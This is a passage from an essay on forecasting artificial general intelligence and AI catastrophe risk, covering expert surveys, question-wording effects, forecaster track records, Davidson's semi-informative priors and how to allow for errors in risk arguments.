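The two dates from 2023 are the strangest in the table. Researchers asked about tasks gave 2047, while those asked about occupations gave 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job too. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected people to build AI that was better at everything and then leave it unused for several generations.

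Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before researchers gave a date for the automation of all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a judge will probably name a later year than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

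A second difference in wording also had a large effect. Half of the researchers saw a probability, such as 50%, and supplied the number of years, while the other half saw a number of years and supplied the probability. For the task question, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Many researchers seem to have had no settled forecast and to have made one up in response to the question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both question forms and both definitions, and suggests a more modest summary of a 20% chance by 2048 that all tasks or occupations can be automated, and an 80% chance by 2103.

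Quoting either 2047 or 2116 alone is therefore misleading. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more informative, because the wording should bias the answers the same way each time. For all tasks, the date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. For all occupations, it was 2136, 2164, 2116 and 2098 in the same surveys. Since 2022, the date for tasks has moved 18 years closer and the date for occupations 66 years closer. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

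Even careful readers can confuse the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about the effect of wording but then describes the task question as being about when machines could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The question is actually about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is a far higher standard.

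The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is easy to misread for a different reason. Its experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They named 2050 as the halfway date only on the assumption that this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%, and it passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.) The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, which makes about 20% overall. Their standard is high, too. The system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk job, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

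The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct a misleading summary of one of the panel's answers. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will say progress was rapid without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

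Forecasts depend on who is asked about as much as on what they are asked. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk already believe that powerful AI is coming, which helps to explain why their date is 2033. The larger surveys may miss the laboratories' own staff because, as Portfolio notes, the leading companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Their absence probably makes the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the laboratories. Laboratory employees may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have a financial and professional stake in them.

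### The odds of catastrophe

An older benchmark for the chance of disaster is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists argued for months over the chance that various dangers would wipe out humanity. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel considered a less extreme outcome, the death of over 10% of the world's people within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider range of harms and surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put a question to 50 Nordic researchers and experts, as reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

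| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | 88 superforecasters, plus specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
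| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers, over three wordings | Much the same | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | A risk causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
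| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| Omni, on Svenska Dagbladet's survey | November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

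The claim that AI researchers now put the danger at about 10% comes from the December 2024 survey. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median. The figure is right, but "now" overstates how current it is, because the answers were over 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

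A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. Across the three wordings combined, the share of researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so once slightly more than half had reached 10%, the median jumped from 5% to 10%. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

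One version of the 2023 question also asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, while another asked how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause them. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But 51% of those asked about the second gave it at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the first. The difference is small, and the two versions went to different people, but the result resembles the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made over the invasion of Poland.

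A headline figure also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five researchers say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is about 17%, close to the real results of 2023, but four of the five would reject either figure as their own estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observed that newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also included permanent disempowerment. One of the 59 people at the summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility.

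"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. The 272 experts gave most of the risks on their list more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but their survey's threshold was a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, while the Forecasting Research Institute's is the death of one person in ten. A $100 billion cyberattack in which nobody died would count as a catastrophe under the survey's definition but not under the institute's. The institute's definition also excludes a future in which machines take permanent control and nobody dies.

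Its two conditional figures can't stand alone either. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario 20% likely, and treats everything else as slow, should give a catastrophe by 2100 a chance of

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

At 60% for the rapid scenario, the total is 6.8%. The 20% and 60% are invented, but they show how a disagreement about dates leads to a disagreement about danger. Individual estimates often depend on conditions as well. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites roughly 50%, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A low estimate can depend on the opposite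 assumption. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of the essayist Hanania pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict AI, so it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it.

### Who didn't answer?

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded, and about 10% in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the make-up of the sample, but within each group, the worried may still have been more likely to reply.

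In the 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts had written to 19,874 addresses. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought there was no danger, those 760 would still be nearly 4% of the people invited. The survey therefore shows that the worry extends well beyond a few people at Anthropic, though it can't establish what the typical AI researcher thinks.

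Existential risk may not be what researchers worry about most. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named it as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

Small or self-selected groups produce the most extreme figures. In Svenska Dagbladet's survey, the estimates of 60–80% came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before anyone had spoken. That is ten times the researchers' median of 5% on a similar question. The study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, so the audience's average is very weak evidence about AI.

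Debate doesn't reliably produce agreement either. The 2022 tournament offered rewards for persuading the other side, but the superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute later chose people from both extremes and had them debate AI for eight weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

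Language models agree more closely than people do on the odds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much the same text, in which people often mention 10%, so their agreement probably reflects what people have written more than the risk itself.

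### How good is the record?

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, was annoyed, and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy released would grow enormously.

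Rutherford, a leading expert in the field, was right that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly concluded that every other method would fail too. But Szilard didn't know which element would work, and years of searching got him nowhere. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that there was no longer much point in keeping it. That same month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. The first reactor, which Szilard helped design, ran in December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech.

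AI's pioneers erred in the other direction. Herbert Simon, one of them, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not reliably recognise a cup. People remember Rutherford and Simon because they were so wrong, so we can't tell from these two cases how often experts are wrong.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and recent ones looked much like old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised, since experts do best when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, as weather forecasters do, and nobody forecasting human-level AI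 gets that.

The finding weakens any claim that human-level AI is about twenty years away, even an expert's, but it doesn't show that the true date is later. If people in 1965 and in 2012 both said "twenty years" out of habit, their answers are little evidence for either an earlier or a later date.

More recent forecasts are a better test because many included probabilities and early deadlines. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts against what had happened since 2022. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the questions that had come due, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems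 had reached it. Both groups had also underestimated AI scores on several standard tests.

The 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. In April and May it forecast the longest METR time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. But forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI reviewed predictions people made at the start of 2025 about that year's progress and found that typical forecasts of test scores were fairly close, with some too high and others too low. The forecasters badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make, however.

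These checks don't show whether anyone can forecast a catastrophe. In the tournament data, the institute found that people who gave extinction high odds did about as well on the short-term questions as people who gave it low odds.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction in three ways, and that none of them works for AI. An insurer can count past accidents, but there is no suitable reference class for the arrival of superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid striking the Earth from a well-tested theory and records of past impacts, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI would cause extinction. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't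 restrict what people do based on somebody's guess, however precisely it is stated. They returned to the argument in their newsletter in September 2026, after Hubinger's figure had made headlines.

A good record on other questions is not much help, because small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. At least one disaster will happen about 63% of the time if the first is right, and about 1% of the time if the second is, so a hundred cases would let us begin to tell them apart. But human extinction is a single case. Both forecasters think it most likely won't happen, so we learn almost nothing if it doesn't, and if it does, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

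The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a more political objection in her book *Prophecy* (2026). She argues that there are no facts about the future yet, and that people who predict what society will do are often trying to influence it. A company that calls human-level AI inevitable may persuade investors and governments to act as though it were, and so help bring it about. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast. The objection fits predictions of progress better than predictions of doom, because someone like Coxon publishes his warning hoping to prevent what he predicts. It also applies to reassurance, since people who are told that nothing will go wrong can end up taking fewer precautions.

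The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a person who refuses to give a number still acts on one. The woman with the used car can decline to estimate the chance of a breakdown, but she still has to decide whether to buy the £600 warranty. If she cares only about money and declines it, she is acting as though the chance of a £2,000 repair were below 30% (£600 ÷ £2,000). Similarly, a government that does nothing about the risk of human extinction from AI is acting as though that risk were too small to justify acting.

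Vague words can also hide a number. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi dismissed a chain reaction in uranium as a "remote possibility". His fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was hardly remote if it might kill them, and compared it to a doctor giving a pneumonia patient a 10% chance of dying. Fermi's 10% was a personal judgement, not based on any record of past chain reactions, but stating it let Rabi see that they disagreed more about how to act than about physics. Within weeks they had experiments to settle the question, whereas nobody has such experiments for AI risk.

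The reply has limits, because the woman's refusal shows only that her implied chance is below 30%, and even that assumes she is weighing costs against benefits. She may instead distrust the garage. A government may likewise reject a measure because it doubts the measure would work, whatever it thinks of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, not inaction, and they think a government should give its citizens reasons that even those who reject the forecast could accept. Everyone has to act on some view of the odds, but that doesn't mean a law should rest on a figure such as 10%.

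Their argument is therefore strongest against someone who uses a particular number to justify a particular restriction. It doesn't support a low number, such as Huang's 0%, any more than a high one.

### Is there room for "negligible"?

Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers do disagree on the number, but about three-quarters of them put it at 1% or higher, so there is some agreement that the danger isn't trivial.

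The surveys give very little support to the view that the chance of human-level AI by the late 2030s is negligible. Even on the question about occupations, which produced the latest dates, respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2037 machines could do every job, including manual work, better and more cheaply than people. In the Cybernews poll, 4% of researchers said that nobody could ever build AGI. A sceptic who puts the chance of human-level AI by the late 2030s below 1% might still be right, as Szilard was against Rutherford, but would need an argument strong enough to outweigh the judgment of nearly everyone who has answered these surveys.

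People who doubt the danger have stronger support. The superforecasters, who had a proven record on other subjects, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. They had underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to raise their figure, since the 2026 panel thought rapid progress made a catastrophe about five times as likely. That reason isn't decisive, because someone who misjudged AI's performance in mathematics competitions could still be right that people would keep control of it. Even unadjusted, 0.38% is about one chance in 260, and the superforecasters rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war or an engineered disease.

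Someone who calls the danger negligible, say one in a million, must be extremely confident that the worried researchers are wrong. If she gives a weight of one in a hundred to their view that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and otherwise assumes there is no danger, her total is already one in a thousand. To reach one in a million, she would have to give their view a weight of one in 100,000. Neither side's record in forecasting AI justifies that much confidence, or the confidence of someone who puts the danger at 95%.

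## How can anyone set a probability with so little to go on?

Someone who distrusts the surveys still needs a prior, because Bayes' rule can only adjust a probability she already has. The oldest way to choose one is the principle of indifference, which means giving every possibility the same probability when she has no reason to think any one more likely than another. This works well for a die, whose six faces differ only in their markings, so each gets a probability of one in six.

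Giving every possibility the same probability works badly for human-level AI. Suppose a forecaster reasons that people will either build it this decade or not. With two possibilities, this decade gets 50%. But she could equally have reasoned that people will build it either this decade or in one of the next ninety-nine, which would give this decade 1%. Her evidence is the same in both cases, but the answer depends on how she divides up the future, which doesn't come already divided as a die does into faces. People on both sides of the AI debate make this mistake. Those who say "Nobody knows, so it's fifty-fifty" divide the future into two possibilities, and those who ask "why our decade, of all decades?" divide it into a hundred.

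### Learning from seventy years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to let experience correct a starting guess. His example, as Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, retells it, is a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. If she simply counted successes, she would be certain of tomorrow's sunrise after only three days. Laplace instead assumed that, at the start, every daily chance of a sunrise between 0% and 100% was equally likely. From this he worked out that the probability of another sunrise is

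(N + 1)/(N + 2).

Someone who has seen three sunrises can set the probability of another at 4/5 by counting as if, before the first morning, she had already seen the sun rise once and fail to rise once.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule of succession to AGI. He counted each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as one attempt to build AGI. All 70 attempts up to 2026 have failed. By Laplace's rule, the chance of success is 1 in 72 in the next year and about 12% over the next ten years.

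Davidson thinks such figures are too high because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. By that rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have thought AGI as likely as not within a year, and 91% likely within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast. The rule also shares a flaw with the principle of indifference, because its answer depends on how one divides up the problem, in this case on what counts as one attempt. Counting every two years as an attempt, instead of every year, lowers the chance of success in the first ten years to 83%. Counting every month as an attempt raises it to 99%.

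Davidson's solution is to choose the chance for the first year deliberately. Call it 1/F. After n years of failure, the next year has a chance of 1/(F + n), so it fails with probability (F + n − 1)/(F + n). The year after that, if it comes to it, fails with probability (F + n)/(F + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

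1 − (F + n − 1)/(F + n + m − 1).

For F = 300, n = 70 and m = 10, this is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. Laplace's rule is the special case F = 2.

| F | Date by which success had a 50% chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 100 | 2055 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 300 | 2255 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
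| 1,000 | 2955 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 11955 | 1 in 10,070 | 0.1% |

F represents how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Setting F to 300 means assuming that a sensible observer in 1956 would have expected the work to take about 300 years, with a wide margin of error.

AI's decades of disappointment, which sceptics often cite, make surprisingly little difference with any of the larger values of F. For F = 300, seventy failures lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson compares this to arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. A visitor who had expected rain every other day should now expect it about one day in twelve, but one who had expected it one day in fifty should move only to one in sixty, because she would have predicted ten dry days anyway. Similarly, anyone who gives AGI a very low chance in the coming decade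 must be relying more on an initial belief that the task would take many centuries than on the failures so far.

### Choosing F

To choose F, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. Since the list leaves out failed projects, he thought a cautious reader might give AGI a 25% chance within its first century, which makes F about 300. Technologies that transform work and society are rarer. If history contains only two, F should be above 130. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 well-known conjectures a year, although proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Finally, he checked that his method wouldn't predict too many other inventions. Scientists are pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies at once, and few of us expect most of them within a decade, so he doubted that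 F could be much below 100.

He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

Even the starting date is open to argument. People have always tried to save themselves work, so a sceptic could start counting in 5000 BC. With thousands of extra failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2%, whatever F is. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its progress, those seven thousand years counted as only about 139 modern ones. For F = 300, the chance by 2036 was then 3.1%, against 4.2% when he began in 1956. (His figures are higher than those in the table because he was writing when 2036 was about 16 years away.)

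A calendar year is a crude unit for modern times too, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting an attempt each time the total amount of research ever done on AI rose by 1%, so faster growth means more attempts per year. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, but the number of AI papers had recently grown by 11.4% a year. Allowing for this growth raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

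Davidson also counted each 1% rise in the computing used to develop the largest AI system as an attempt, in case computing power drives progress. His central estimate then rose to 15%, because computing had become much cheaper and companies were spending far more on it. In his cautious forecast, the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more. Many of the attempts Davidson expected by 2036 have therefore already taken place and failed, which lowers the probability in his framework. But the companies' budgets may also allow for many more attempts than he expected, which would raise it.

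Davidson combined the three versions by giving each a weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. This gave a probability of about 8% that AGI would be built by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%, and he says he set the weights by intuition.

### What the reviewers disliked

Davidson asked several academics to review the work before he published it. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, contrasted mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them, so that readers have to search for them (*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2020). The complaint is fair, because the result depends on F, a starting date, a unit of effort and a set of weights, and altering any of these can change the result greatly.

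Another reviewer thought it was the most serious attempt yet to estimate when AGI will arrive, but wouldn't have bet money on the answer. The model assumes that every attempt to build AGI has the same unknown chance of success, but a war or a government hostile to AI could suddenly change that chance. The reviewer's main objection was to using a single probability. You would give heads 50% if you knew a coin was fair, but you might also give it 50%, by symmetry, if you had no idea how someone had weighted the coin. The number is the same even though you know much less in the second case. The reviewer would have preferred a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, which can change what a person ought to do.

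These objections concern how much we can trust the 8%, but they don't give us a reason to replace it with a much lower number. The reviewer who disliked single probabilities even said that Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other, if we must have one. Decision-makers often have nothing better than an estimate like this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

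Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. One reader commented that the model is useless because it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" in AI research, let alone give it a probability. Research isn't a series of coin tosses, but Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. That model gave much lower annual chances of AGI in the early years. After a few decades, its annual chances came within a factor of two of those in his original model, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one.

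A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for a higher probability. The reasoning was that if interest in AI grows exponentially until somebody builds AGI, most of the people who ever wonder about the date will live near the end of that period, so anyone wondering about it now is probably near the end too. But the enthusiasts of 1965 could have made the same argument. It also assumes that interest stops growing because AGI arrives, when it might stop because people give up.

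### Is this decade like any other?

Davidson's method deliberately leaves out most of what we know. He compares the result to the opinion of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. The rest of us have also seen what the systems can do. A philosopher and an AI researcher argued online about how much difference that should make. They were discussing superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI, but the same reasoning applies to both.

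The philosopher thought that reasonable people must allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this was enough to justify precautions. The researcher replied that superintelligence might arrive in any of so many decades that the chance for any single one is far below 1%, so anyone who claims more for the coming decade needs evidence. The researcher saw hardly any, arguing that language models can't identify the abilities they lack and then learn them, and that most of the ideas behind these models are old. On this view, the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, a neural network design from 2017.

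The philosopher answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive soon after a burst of progress that has surprised nearly everyone, at a time when many experts take the prospect seriously, than in a decade with neither. The philosopher could not believe that a list of the hundred greatest periods of advance in computing before superintelligence, drawn up at the end of history, would not include ours.

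The researcher countered with the example of Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. Menabrea had written that the machine could carry out "the conceptions of intelligence". In her notes, Lovelace warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, and remarked that people tend to overrate what interests them at first and undervalue it later. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast, but Babbage never finished the machine, and the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, came about a century later, in 1945. The philosopher replied that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would hit an obstacle and still have been right to think rapid progress more likely then than in an average decade.

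Lovelace's story and Herbert Simon's failed forecast of 1965 are good reasons to expect that rapid progress will stall, but they don't justify putting the chance that it continues far below 1%. If 99 in every 100 promising periods came to nothing, ours would still have a 1% chance of being the exception.

The researcher's starting point is also hard to defend, because it applies the principle of indifference to an unstated number of decades. To get 0.1% for one decade, we have to spread the possible dates evenly over a thousand decades. In Davidson's table, 0.1% corresponds to someone in 1956 expecting to wait until about the year 11955 for an even chance of AGI. That is a very strong opinion to hold before looking at any evidence. The philosopher's list has a milder form of the same weakness. If superintelligence is equally likely to follow any of a hundred great periods, ours gets 1%, but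 it would get 5% if the list had only twenty.

The researcher also said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Another participant answered that AGI isn't extraordinary in the way a miracle is, because it breaks no known law of physics and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. This participant suggested a 25% chance within a century, but admitted that might be far too high. Spread evenly over the century, 25% is 2.5% a decade, and a fifth of that is still 0.5%.

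Bayes' rule can separate disagreement about the prior from disagreement about the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that progress like that of the past few years is 90% likely if AGI will arrive within ten years and 10% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 9, which raises the table's prior of 2.6% to about 20%, and a prior of 0.1% to 0.9%. But a person who thinks language models are a dead end would expect impressive chatbots whether or not AGI was close. If she thinks such progress is 60% likely without AGI, rather than 10%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and 2.6% rises only to 3.9%.

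The probability for the coming decade could therefore be anywhere from well under 1% to about 20%, and the evidence matters as much as the prior. If models start to do months of research without help, a ratio near 1 will become harder to justify. But the calculation should start from the calendar-year prior, because the priors based on research effort and computing already include some of the growth behind the recent progress. Applying the full ratio to them would count that growth twice.

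### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Any estimate may rest on a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for this. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

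P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a danger sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Her total is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

or about 0.6%. That is six times what her argument says, and most of it comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake.

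The effect is much greater for very small probabilities. One participant in the online debate guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning behind this guess is wrong, and a one in a hundred chance of extinction in that case, the total risk is about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. The same allowance for error would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

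Serious errors are not rare, even among careful people. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An error may lie in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric. It may lie in the model, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7 and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the background theory may be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm. The supposed proof that machine learning can't produce a human-like mind failed because of its model, as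 the Castle Bravo prediction did.

*Probing the Improbable* uses particle physics as its main test case. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis, which involved about 30 steps, put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

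The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so as far as anyone can tell the original conclusion was right.

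Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that could consume the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No single human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. More usefully, Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings gave several arguments for safety in their written analysis, so an error in one would leave the others intact. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed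 dense stars that astronomers can still see.

People who doubt AI risk can do the same. Someone who thinks AGI is remote, and has a separate reason to think people could control it, is safer from her own mistakes than someone who relies on either belief alone. The reasons do have to be separate. If she thinks AGI is both remote and controllable because language models are unreliable, one discovery could undermine both beliefs.

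### How far can the method be pushed?

The weak point is the fallback number, the probability of disaster if the argument fails. The sceptic chose 5%, but 0.5% would have made her total 0.14%, and 50% would have made it about 5%. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the fallback should be for the Large Hadron Collider, but they thought it would be too bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that putting it above 0.15% is just as bold.

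Anyone can inflate any fear if they are free to choose the fallback, which is the probability of disaster if our reasoning is wrong. Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If we set the fallback at 50%, we will never dare to drop one. *Probing the Improbable* answers that we know of no way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection by noting that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but people can claim any probability, so the fallback needs better support.

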